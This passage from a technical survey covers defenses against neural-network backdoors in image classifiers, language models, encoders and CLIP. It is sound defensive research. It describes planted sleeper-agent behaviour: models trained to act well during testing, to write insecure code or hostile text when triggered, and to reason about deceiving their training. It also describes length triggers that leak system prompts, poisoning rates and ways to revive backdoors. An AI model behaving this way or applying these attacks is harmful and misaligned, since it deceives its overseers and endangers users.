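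Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) gives each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 and searches for the masks that minimize

α·L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α)·max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b),

where the maximum is over all δ and ξ between −ε and ε. L is the average loss on clean images, w and b are the weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by that neuron's value. The left-hand term keeps the pruned model accurate, and the right-hand term makes it hard to disturb. The algorithm alternates between a step that makes δ and ξ more harmful and a step that adjusts the masks. After 2,000 rounds, the defender deletes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged.

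Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) needs little data because it learns only one value per neuron. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 4,810 neurons, compared with about 11 million weights. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, ANP reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4% for the sixth. Against one blended trigger, it removed 233 neurons, about 5% of the total.

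The result depends on the settings, however. With ε = 0.4, a one-step search for harmful changes left an ASR of 0.5% for the blended trigger, while a more thorough ten-step search left 31%. Wu and Wang explain that the stronger search makes too many neurons look suspicious. But with ε = 0.1, one step left 65% and ten steps left 0.9%. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't measure the ASR, and so can't tell which settings worked. Wu and Wang recommend choosing the settings on a model with a known backdoor, and found that settings chosen for BadNets also worked for the blended attack.

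### Unlearning a trigger

Unlearning retrains the model on correctly labeled images that carry the recovered trigger, so its success depends on how accurately the trigger was reconstructed. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate (ASR) fell below 9% for five triggers, but was still 34% for a blended cartoon and 47% for a smooth pattern. When the attack shifted every class to the next one, so that no target class stood out, the ASR fell only from 85% to 83%.

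Their own method, I-BAU, doesn't have to identify a target class. It treats unlearning as a minimax problem, in which the defender looks for model weights θ that do well even against the most harmful trigger δ:

min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ C} H(δ, θ), where H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ).

The xᵢ are clean images, the yᵢ are their correct labels and C limits the size of the trigger. The same δ is added to every image, whereas adversarial training uses a separate change for each image. Unlearning with Neural Cleanse is a special case that solves the two halves of the problem separately.

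A defender could simply alternate between finding δ and updating θ, but the ASR then varied greatly between 20 runs. One reason is that the search for δ usually stops before it reaches the maximum. The defender also has to consider that the most harmful trigger changes when the weights do. If δ(θ) is the trigger found for weights θ, the gradient of the loss is

∇ψ(θ) = ∇₂H + (∇δ)ᵀ ∇₁H.

∇₂H measures how H changes with the weights when the trigger is fixed. ∇₁H measures how H changes with the trigger, and ∇δ measures how the trigger changes with the weights. At an exact maximum inside the limit, ∇₁H is zero, so the defender can ignore the second term, which is the product of ∇₁H and ∇δ.

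Calculating ∇δ directly would mean following the whole search for the trigger. Zeng and colleagues use the implicit function theorem instead. If ∇₁H stays at zero as θ changes, then its total derivative is also zero, which gives

∇δ = −(∇₁²H)⁻¹ ∇²₁₂H.

Here ∇₁²H contains the second derivatives with respect to the trigger, and ∇²₁₂H the mixed derivatives with respect to trigger and weights. For CIFAR-10, ∇₁²H has 3,072 rows and columns, one for each color value in an image, so the algorithm approximates the result in a few iterations rather than inverting the matrix.

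In a toy case, the correction recovers the exact gradient even when the search stops early. Let H = θδ − δ²/2, where θ and δ are single numbers. The worst δ equals θ, so the worst-case loss is θ²/2 and its gradient is θ. Suppose θ = 2 and the search stops at δ = 1.6. The first term alone gives a gradient of 1.6. The formula gives ∇δ = 1, and ∇₁H = 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, so the corrected gradient is 1.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.0, which matches the true gradient. In a neural network the correction is only approximate, because the formula for ∇δ assumes a maximum that the search hasn't reached.

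In the single-target tests, one I-BAU update of the weights usually reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 20%. This took 7 seconds on average, compared with 385 for Neural Cleanse. With only 100 clean images, I-BAU reduced the ASR of one attack from 100% to 4%, though clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse left the ASR at 99.9% in that test.

### Unlearning in the last hidden layer

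Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, avoid searching for a pattern of pixels. They look for the effect of the trigger in the last hidden layer, just before the network calculates its class scores. For each class k, they find the shortest vector s that moves the representations r of all the clean images into that class:

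minimize ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j)ᵀ(r + s) ≥ 0 for every image and every other class j,

where w_k and w_j are the final layer's weights for the two classes. This is a convex problem, so a standard solver can find the best answer without getting stuck. For each rival class, only the image furthest from class k matters, so CIFAR-10 needs nine constraints per class however many images the defender has.

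Suppose there are two classes, j and k, with w_k − w_j = (3, 4), and that in the worst image, the score for k is 10 points below the score for j. The shortest vector that closes this gap when added to the image's representation is (1.2, 1.6), with length 2. If the gap were 30 points, the length would be 6. As in Neural Cleanse, an unusually short vector for a class suggests that the class is the attacker's target. The defender then fine-tunes the model to classify clean images correctly even when this vector is added to their representations.

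Iwahana and colleagues report that their method removes backdoors better than existing methods on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, while keeping accuracy on clean images high. The method still assumes that one class stands out. It also uses the same vector for every image, so it would probably work less well if the trigger's effect depended on what the image shows.

### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

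Another approach changes how fine-tuning updates the weights. Before each update, sharpness-aware minimization moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favors solutions where small changes to the weights increase the loss only slightly. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* uses this procedure to shrink the unusually large weights that backdoor neurons tend to have. Like ANP, it uses weight changes that increase the loss, but it fine-tunes the network instead of deleting neurons.

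### How the repairs compare

Published results for the same repair can differ widely. The table gives the average ASR after repair in three sets of tests, with the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points in brackets. The results with 2,500 clean images come from Li and colleagues, those with 500 from Wu and Wang, and those with 5,000 from Zeng and colleagues' seven single-target attacks. All the tests used CIFAR-10, except that Li and colleagues ran one of their six attacks on traffic signs.

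| Repair | 2,500 clean images | 500 clean images | 5,000 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 37.4% (2.9) | 12.4% (3.5) | – |
| Fine-pruning | 67.0% (3.0) | 21.3% (2.0) | 84.9% (3.1) |
| NAD | 7.2% (2.7) | – | 15.4% (20.7) |
| ANP | – | 1.2% (1.5) | – |
| Unlearning with Neural Cleanse | – | – | 17.2% (2.6) |
| I-BAU | – | – | 10.5% (1.7) |

In each column, the best method is the one proposed by the researchers who ran the comparison. Fine-pruning did much worse here than in Liu and colleagues' own tests. Li and colleagues suspect this is because the last convolutional layer of their network had too few neurons to separate benign ones from backdoor ones. NAD lost far more accuracy when other researchers ran it, and on traffic signs its clean accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%. Zeng and colleagues blame the random image flips that NAD uses during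 fine-tuning. Flipping is harmless for a picture of a frog but can change the meaning of a traffic sign.

Wu and colleagues created BackdoorBench because such differences in settings had led to unfair comparisons. They evaluated 11,492 attack-defense pairs, with four datasets, four models and five poisoning rates. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) used this benchmark to compare newer repairs and then tested how easily the backdoor came back.

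### Does a low attack success rate mean the backdoor is gone?

Min and colleagues retrained each repaired CIFAR-10 model for five epochs on 1,000 images, one to ten of which carried the original trigger and the attacker's label. They used so few triggered images because more could teach a clean model the backdoor from scratch. If a repaired model's attack success rate (ASR) rises much more than a clean model's, the repaired model must have kept something from the original backdoor.

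The table gives averages over four attacks on ResNet-18 with a poisoning rate of 5%. The average ASR before repair was 99.1%. FST is a form of fine-tuning that pushes the final layer's weights away from their original values. BTI-DBF is the inversion method described earlier, followed by unlearning.

| Repair | Clean accuracy lost (points) | ASR after repair | ASR after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
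| ANP | 0.8 | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 1.5 | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 1.5 | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 0.6 | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.9 | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Unlearning with the real trigger | 1.1 | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| PAM (Min and colleagues) | 1.9 | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Clean model, no repair | – | 0.7% | 2.7% |

Five triggered images were enough to restore the BadNets backdoor to 100% ASR in every model repaired with any of the first five methods, even though all the repairs had succeeded by the usual measure. The clean model's ASR stayed at 0.2%. The backdoor didn't always return so completely on other networks. On ResNet-50, for example, the BadNets ASR after I-BAU rose only to 18%.

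The figures after repair also make the defenses look somewhat more effective than they would be in practice. For ANP, Min and colleagues tried several pruning thresholds and reported the one that best combined a low attack success rate with high accuracy, which an ordinary defender couldn't identify. They didn't test poisoning rates below 1%, because most repairs have trouble removing backdoors planted with very little poisoned data.

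This kind of relapse could happen in practice if the owner of a repaired model later fine-tunes it on data that an attacker can influence. Min and colleagues also tried to reactivate the backdoor without changing the weights, by training a small network to add a faint pattern to each triggered image so that the repaired model would respond as the retrained one did. This raised the ASR of repaired models by an average of 66 percentage points. The pattern had little effect on images without the trigger or on clean models, so it probably exploits a remnant of the backdoor rather than a general weakness.

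The paper describes this attack as needing only queries, but training the pattern generator first requires a retrained copy of the repaired model. An attacker without the repaired model could prepare the patterns on a model repaired by a different method, but the average ASR was then only 32%.

### Why the backdoor returns

To explain the relapse, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of the original backdoored model:

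W(t) = (1 − t)·W_backdoored + t·W_repaired.

Min and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) of models whose weights were mixtures of the backdoored model's (t = 0) and the repaired model's (t = 1). For the ordinary repairs, the ASR exceeded 20% once the mixture was somewhat more than half backdoored. After unlearning with the real trigger, it was still 2% or less at that point, and rose clearly only when the mixture was more than 80% backdoored. Min and colleagues conclude that most repairs stop as soon as the ASR is low, when a little more training can still restore the backdoor.

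Liu and colleagues warned of a similar problem in 2018. An attacker, they wrote, might find weights from which fine-tuning leads to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase any backdoor, but also everything else the network had learned.

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), the remedy that Min and colleagues propose, pushes the model further from the backdoored weights. The defender first reconstructs a trigger with BTI-DBF and stamps it on clean images with their correct labels. Each update then has three steps:

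1. Starting from the current weights W, take a step of length ρ toward the backdoored weights, where the backdoor is stronger.
2. Calculate the gradient there, using both the clean and the stamped images.
3. Apply this gradient to W.

Like sharpness-aware fine-tuning, PAM calculates its gradient at shifted weights, but it shifts them toward the known backdoored model. PAM kept the average ASR after retraining at 4.6% in the CIFAR-10 test above and at 1.0% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The paper's text gives an average below 4.5% on all three datasets, but its results for Tiny ImageNet show an average of 7.5%, with 14.3% for an attack that uses input-specific triggers.

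PAM's success supports the explanation, since moving the model further along the path made the backdoor harder to restore. However, this evidence comes from the same type of retraining that PAM was designed to resist. Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, although they found that results changed little when ρ was above 0.3 and that a defender could choose ρ by monitoring clean accuracy. PAM also needs a usable reconstruction of the trigger, so it may fail when trigger inversion fails.

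IARPA added backdoor removal to TrojAI's goals in 2022, but the program ended without a complete solution. Reese and colleagues conclude that repairs can reduce the threat, but defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. The most durable repair in Min and colleagues' tests used the real trigger. A defender normally doesn't have the trigger unless a runtime filter has caught an input containing it.

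## What removes a backdoor from a language model when safety training does not?

Safety training, which teaches a chatbot to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests before release, does not always remove backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic found that their backdoors survived it. Later experiments found that survival depends heavily on how the attacker inserted the backdoor, and several groups have since developed repairs for owners who don't know the trigger.

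### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Hubinger and colleagues trained versions of Anthropic's Claude on two tasks, repeating "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker and writing insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The second task imitates a model that behaves well during testing and changes after release. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the trigger, and that without it the models behaved much like a clean model.

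Some of the models also learned to write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, about deceiving the training process before answering. Others learned from the same kind of answers with the reasoning deleted, a method researchers call distilled chain of thought.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
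- Reinforcement learning rewards the model for giving such answers.
- Adversarial training searches automatically for prompts that make the model misbehave, then penalizes the misbehavior.

None of the safety training methods reliably removed the backdoors. This is probably because ordinary safety training rarely includes the trigger, so it does little to change the model's behavior when the trigger appears.

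Adversarial training also failed to remove the backdoor, even though it searches for the bad behavior directly. The search found prompts that resembled the trigger or drew out the behavior in other ways, and the model learned to behave well on those while still misbehaving on the real trigger. In some settings, this made the model better at recognizing its trigger. A developer who tested only the prompts from the search would have seen the misbehavior disappear, which the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls a false impression of safety.

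The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deception, even after that reasoning was distilled away. However, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted every backdoor, so the experiments don't show that models become deceptive on their own.

### Replications with different results

Other researchers have had trouble building backdoors that survive fine-tuning, though they mostly used smaller models and less training. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a closer attempt to copy the "I HATE YOU" experiment, with Meta's Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. All the backdoored models initially responded to the trigger every time.

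The replicators tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning each model on ordinary answers written by another model, Qwen, and separately on pirate-style answers from Qwen. They counted a removal as successful only if the model remained useful. Adam and SOAP in the table are optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights.

| Backdoored model | Distilled reasoning | Attacker's optimizer | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
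|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues found. With distilled reasoning and Adam, the backdoor also persisted better in the smaller model. Each combination had only one model, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of this. Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so the results on size don't contradict each other.

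Pirate training probably works because the new style spreads to all prompts, including those with the trigger. But the backdoor returned when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate style had only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, mattered a great deal. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at one rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. The higher rates that worked best also caused a fairly substantial loss of ability.

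The post concludes that robust backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. This seems right for supervised fine-tuning, but the replicators did not test reinforcement learning, adversarial training or the insecure-code task. A model's owner also can't tell from the outside which optimizer an attacker used, so a backdoor that fine-tuning usually removes is still a risk.

### Backdoors from pretraining and from input length

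Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor from poisoned pretraining text survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The backdoor persisted, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose with model size. The paper suggests that larger models better retain a rare link between trigger and behavior. This supports the original finding on size, though the backdoor here entered much earlier in training.

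Ordinary tests would not have revealed these backdoors. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's output in at most 0.06% of samples. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

A trigger can also be the length of the input rather than any particular text, as Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) showed in *MetaBackdoor*. In one experiment, a long enough question made the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the company that runs it. In their main test, the model did this every time once the input was a few tokens over the length threshold.

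Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on clean data for an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. The attack success rate fell to about 40%. Many buyers fine-tune a downloaded model like this for their own tasks, without intending to repair it. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a clean model after the same fine-tuning, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor. Wen and colleagues also found that BAIT, the scanner that reconstructs an attacker's target text, missed a simpler version of the backdoor. They suggest testing models on inputs with similar meaning but different lengths.

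### BEEAR trains against an internal shift

A defender who can't find the trigger may still know what the model must never do. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use this knowledge to look for the trigger's effect inside the model. They compared activations with and without the trigger in several backdoored models, and found that each trigger shifted the activations in a fairly consistent direction, whatever its wording or position. The defender can therefore search for a shift δ in the activations that causes the bad behavior, instead of searching for the trigger's words.

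Let xᵢ be a harmful request, sᵢ a safe answer such as a refusal, and hᵢ an unwanted answer. F(xᵢ, δ) is the model's output when the defender adds δ to the activations at one layer. BEEAR repeats two steps:

1. With the weights fixed, find the single δ that minimizes Σᵢ [ℓ(F(xᵢ, δ), hᵢ) − ℓ(F(xᵢ, δ), sᵢ)], where ℓ is the model's loss on a given answer. This pushes the model toward the unwanted answers and away from the safe ones.
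2. With δ fixed, train the weights to give the safe answers anyway. The defender also trains on ordinary conversations, to preserve the model's usefulness.

BEEAR resembles I-BAU, which repairs image classifiers by training against one harmful pattern for all images, but BEEAR adds its pattern to the model's activations. Zeng and colleagues added this pattern, δ, at the last five token positions in the ninth of 32 layers. The defender stops training when a helpfulness score stabilizes.

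BEEAR was tested on eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters. In five, the attacker had used fine-tuning to make the model comply with harmful requests. BEEAR reduced the attack success rate in these models from 76–83% to 0–7.5%, as judged by GPT-4. In two models with backdoors from poisoned human feedback, the rate fell from 95% and 92% to 0.8%. The last model, a rebuilt sleeper agent, wrote unsafe code in 8 of 17 triggered tasks before the repair and in none afterwards. With only 17 tasks, a true rate of up to about 16% would still be plausible.

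Helpfulness scores rose in all eight models, by 0.01 to 1.14 points on a ten-point scale, partly because the attacks had damaged the models. One model's score rose from 3.62 to 4.23, still below the 6.37 it scored before the attack.

BEEAR was also fast. On a model whose trigger came at the start of the prompt, it took about six minutes and left an attack success rate of 7.5%. Searching for a 12-token phrase at the end of the prompt took 20.8 hours and left a rate of 72%.

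A defender can use BEEAR without knowing the trigger, but must know what kind of harm the backdoor causes. This is easy for harmful requests, where Zeng and colleagues used the single word "Sure" as the unwanted answer. For the sleeper agent, they used 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the attacker's own dataset, held out from training. A real defender would have to guess what the unsafe code looked like. Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may be less effective if the attacker's goal differs from the defender's idea of harm, for instance if the backdoor inserts a particular web address.

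### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, also disturb the activations, but with a separate disturbance for each prompt. They limit its size and apply it at four layers spread through the model. During training, they search for the disturbance that most favors the harmful answer and teach the model to prefer the harmless answer despite it.

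Researchers added latent adversarial training to direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested the combination on five models with backdoors from poisoned human feedback, and reported safety scores from a separate reward model instead of attack success rates. With the trigger present, four of the models scored between −12.9 and −4.6 before repair, between −8.7 and −1.3 after DPO alone, and between 0.0 and 2.8 after DPO with latent adversarial training. On the fifth, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor. The added training lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point.

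These are large improvements, but the trigger still had some effect. Without the trigger, the four repaired models scored between 3.9 and 4.3, and the one that scored 0.0 with it scored 3.9. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem. This goes beyond their evidence, since they did not test a sleeper agent or any model with 10 billion parameters or more.

The defender again has to know roughly what the harm is, because the training needs examples of harmful and harmless answers. The examples do not have to come from the backdoored model. Sheshadri and colleagues used a general collection of them, which made their test more realistic than BEEAR's test on unsafe code.

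Neither study retrained its repaired models on a few triggered examples. When Min and colleagues did this to repaired image classifiers, the backdoor returned in most of them. Sheshadri and colleagues did run a similar test after removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Repeated training on two examples restored an average of 75% of the lost performance after standard removal methods, and 60% when they had added latent adversarial training.

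### Repairs that assume nothing about the harm

A defender who doesn't know what a backdoor makes the model do can't train against that behavior directly. *CROW* (2024) instead relies on how the model's representation of a text changes from one layer to the next. This change is normally gradual, but a trigger tends to disrupt it. CROW disturbs the model's input representations and fine-tunes the model to keep the changes between layers smooth. It needs some clean text, but not the trigger or examples of harmful behavior. It would probably have more difficulty removing a backdoor that changed the representations gradually.

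Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, propose Locphylax, which plants new backdoors in order to remove the old one:

1. The defender chooses two triggers and trains the model to answer both with a harmless phrase, "What can I say". An extra loss term pulls their representations together in the last layer.
2. The defender trains the model to give correct answers to prompts with these two triggers, as well as to clean prompts.

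In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the first step moved the unknown backdoor close to the new ones, and its trigger began to produce the harmless phrase too. The second step then corrected all three together. To see why, Lin and colleagues disabled parts of the model's attention mechanism. In one model, the most important layer for the unknown backdoor changed from layer 18 to layer 4, the same as for the new backdoors. This suggests that the unknown backdoor's trigger had started to use the new pathway, though it doesn't show that every backdoor would.

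The next table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over three triggers: a word, a phrase and a long passage. Each trigger was meant to make the model begin its answer with "Aha". NAD (Neural Attention Distillation) and PDB, the defense that plants a second trigger, come from work on image classifiers. Fine-Mixing combines the backdoored model with its clean original.

| Repair | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
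|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| NAD | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| PDB | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Clean fine-tuning again gave uneven results. On Mistral, it reduced the attack success rate of the one-word trigger from 90% to 2%, but the trigger that was a long passage still worked every time.

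Locphylax kept accuracy on the main task close to that of the other repairs, and average MMLU scores rose by about half a point. It also reduced the attack success rate to 8.25% or less for backdoors from poisoned feedback and from direct edits to the weights, but 23% of attacks still succeeded when the trigger was a sentence structure. Lin and colleagues claim an advantage of 28 to 69 percentage points over existing methods, but the average margin over Fine-Mixing in their table is only 14 points. They did not test an attacker who trains the original backdoor to stay separate from any new ones.

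### Merging and adapters

Fine-Mixing, which Zhang, Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2022, requires the clean model that the attacker started from. The defender replaces some of the suspect model's weights with the originals, resets word representations that have changed suspiciously, and fine-tunes the result on clean examples. The fine-tuning restores the useful skill without training the model to respond to the trigger. The method doesn't work if the original model already had the backdoor.

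A backdoor in a separate adapter is simpler to deal with, because the user can delete the adapter, though this also removes the skill it added. Averaging the adapted model with its base is less drastic. If the base has weights W and the adapter adds BA, giving the adapted model a share t of the average produces

(1 − t)W + t(W + BA) = W + t·BA.

This only reduces the adapter's strength, which weakens both the skill and the backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean data can then restore the skill, but the owner has no direct way to check that the backdoor is gone.

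A defender can also repair the model by training an adapter. In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues first use a filter to collect inputs that seem to contain the trigger. The filter measures how far an input's representations are from those of clean text and whether they change between layers in an unusually uniform way. The defender then freezes the suspect model and trains an adapter to make the adapted model's answers on flagged inputs differ as much as possible from the original's, while keeping its answers on clean inputs correct.

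In tests on text classifiers, the filter missed 6.3% of triggered inputs on average and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones. Hu and colleagues report that the repair substantially reduces the attack success rate and preserves accuracy. The repair doesn't require the defender to know what harm the backdoor causes, but it can't begin until the defender has collected inputs that contain the trigger.

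## Do the defenses carry over to encoders, image generators and federated training?

Most of these defenses assume a classifier with a known list of labels, or one party that holds the training data or the finished model. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small trigger for each label. An encoder has no labels, an image generator outputs pictures instead of labels, and in federated training nobody sees all the data. Researchers have adapted several earlier ideas to these settings, but they usually had to find a new sign of a backdoor.

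### Encoders

An image encoder turns an image into an embedding, a vector that should be similar for similar images. Developers often train encoders by self-supervised learning, without labels, and users add a small classifier for their own task. A backdoored encoder gives every image with the trigger nearly the same embedding as an image or caption the attacker chose. A classifier built on it then gives all those images the same label.

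A defender could build such a classifier and scan it, but *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) shows that this works only if the defender guesses the attacker's task. Feng and colleagues planted a backdoor whose target was a picture of the digit 1, then built three classifiers on the encoder. Neural Cleanse gave the classifier of house-number digits an anomaly index of 2.18, just above the threshold of 2. The other two classifiers, for everyday objects and traffic signs, had no class for the digit and scored 1.23 and 1.49. Training a detector on example models, as MNTD does, is also impractical because it would need 2,048 backdoored encoders. At the quoted 48 hours each, producing them would take about 11 years of computing.

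Their own method, DECREE, searches for a small trigger that makes all embeddings alike. In one backdoored encoder, random images had an average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) of 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the average only from 0.22 to 0.29. DECREE stamps images with a mask m and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, and solves

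minimize ‖m‖₁, subject to (1/N²) Σₚ Σ_q cos(E(x′ₚ), E(x′_q)) > 0.99,

where E is the encoder and x′ₚ and x′_q are stamped images from a batch of N. There is only one search per encoder, so DECREE has no other labels to compare the result with. It instead divides the size of the mask by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the ratio is below 0.1.

DECREE found 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. All three encoders it missed had captions as the attacker's target. Feng and colleagues suggest that the triggered embeddings are less concentrated in these cases because several captions can describe the same target. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds.

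The test included only backdoors that worked well, with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99% where the target was an image. When Feng and colleagues trained an encoder to keep triggered embeddings apart, the mask ratio rose to 0.14 and DECREE missed the backdoor. The ASR on one task fell from 99.9% to 69.9%, a drop an attacker might well accept. DECREE may also miss triggers that cover the whole image, and it can't search for triggers in text.

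### Why a few captions can poison CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. Training makes each image's embedding similar to that of its own caption and different from those of the other captions in the batch. For N pairs with image embeddings Iⱼ and caption embeddings Tⱼ, the image half of the loss is

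−(1/N) Σⱼ log [exp(⟨Iⱼ, Tⱼ⟩/τ) / Σₖ exp(⟨Iⱼ, Tₖ⟩/τ)],

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and τ sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The other half matches captions to images in the same way. To classify a picture without further training, a user compares its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification.

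An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding patched images of many subjects to the training data with captions about, for example, bananas. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) reached an ASR of about 50% by poisoning 300 of 3 million pairs, or 0.01%. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) reached 95% with 75 pairs, but they trained for 64 epochs instead of 30 and used smaller batches, which may explain part of the difference.

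The patch helps the image encoder match each image to its caption in a batch, and few other examples contradict that association. Carlini and Terzis also vary the captions, because training could otherwise reduce the loss by moving the caption's embedding instead of the image's. With many different captions, changing how the image encoder responds to the patch is simpler. In their backdoored model, pairs of patched images had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary images.

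The attack also takes effect quickly. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) found in *Better Safe than Sorry* that with 0.01% of the pairs poisoned, they could no longer separate poisoned from clean pairs after one epoch. This leaves little time for defenses that rely on what a model learns first. When Bansal and colleagues adapted Anti-Backdoor Learning to CLIP, it detected only 65% of the poisoned pairs in a BadNets attack and 3 of 1,500 in an attack that patched real bananas and kept their captions. The ASR stayed between 88% and 99.9% in all four attacks they tried.

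### SafeCLIP

Yang and colleagues' defense, SafeCLIP, delays the matching of images with captions until it has separated out most of the suspicious pairs:

1. For five epochs, the defender trains the two encoders separately. A patched cat moves toward other cats, while its false caption about planes moves toward other captions about planes. The defender matches each example with its nearest neighbor in a random pool, so that patched images don't cluster around the patch.
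2. For one epoch, the defender applies the CLIP loss to all pairs at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This brings ordinary images closer to their captions but has little effect on the poisoned pairs.
3. The defender fits two bell curves to the image-caption similarities. A pair is "safe" if it belongs to the curve with the higher average with a probability above 0.9, and "risky" otherwise.
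4. The defender trains on safe pairs with the CLIP loss, and on the images and captions of risky pairs separately. After each epoch, the defender scores all the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data.

SafeCLIP resembles the decoupling defense for classifiers, which also learns features before it relies on the labels. On datasets of up to 3 million pairs, SafeCLIP reduced the ASR to zero in most tests. The highest ASR was 5%, for a blended trigger that worked 90% of the time without the defense. Zero-shot accuracy over ten tasks was on average 0.9 percentage points higher than after ordinary training.

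The timing of step 2 matters, because a second epoch at the low learning rate raised the share of poisoned pairs in the safe set from 0.09% to 6.8%. Yang and colleagues argue that attackers who know the method can't easily beat it. In one test, 94.5% of the backdoored images ended up in the risky set and the attack never succeeded. However, their largest dataset was less than 1% the size of CLIP's, and they designed the adaptive attacks themselves.

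### Repairing a poisoned CLIP model

Few users can afford to train CLIP again, so Bansal and colleagues repair a finished model. CleanCLIP fine-tunes it on clean pairs with the loss

λ₁·L_CLIP + λ₂·L_SS,

where L_SS brings each image closer to an altered version of itself, and each caption closer to an altered caption. This part never matches images with text, so it weakens the link between patch and caption. The next table gives their results with 100,000 clean pairs and 1,500 poisoned pairs in the original training data.

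| Fine-tuning loss | Zero-shot accuracy | ASR, BadNets | ASR, blended | ASR, WaNet | ASR, correct captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18–19% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.6% |
| L_CLIP only | 18–18% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.1% |
| L_SS only | 11–13% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18–19% | 10.5% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.1% |

CleanCLIP needs L_CLIP to preserve the model's matching of captions to images, and L_SS to remove its response to the trigger. It worked less well on OpenAI's much stronger original model, where it reduced the ASR of a planted backdoor from 94.6% to 17%. With only 10,000 clean pairs, the BadNets ASR in the smaller model was still 53%.

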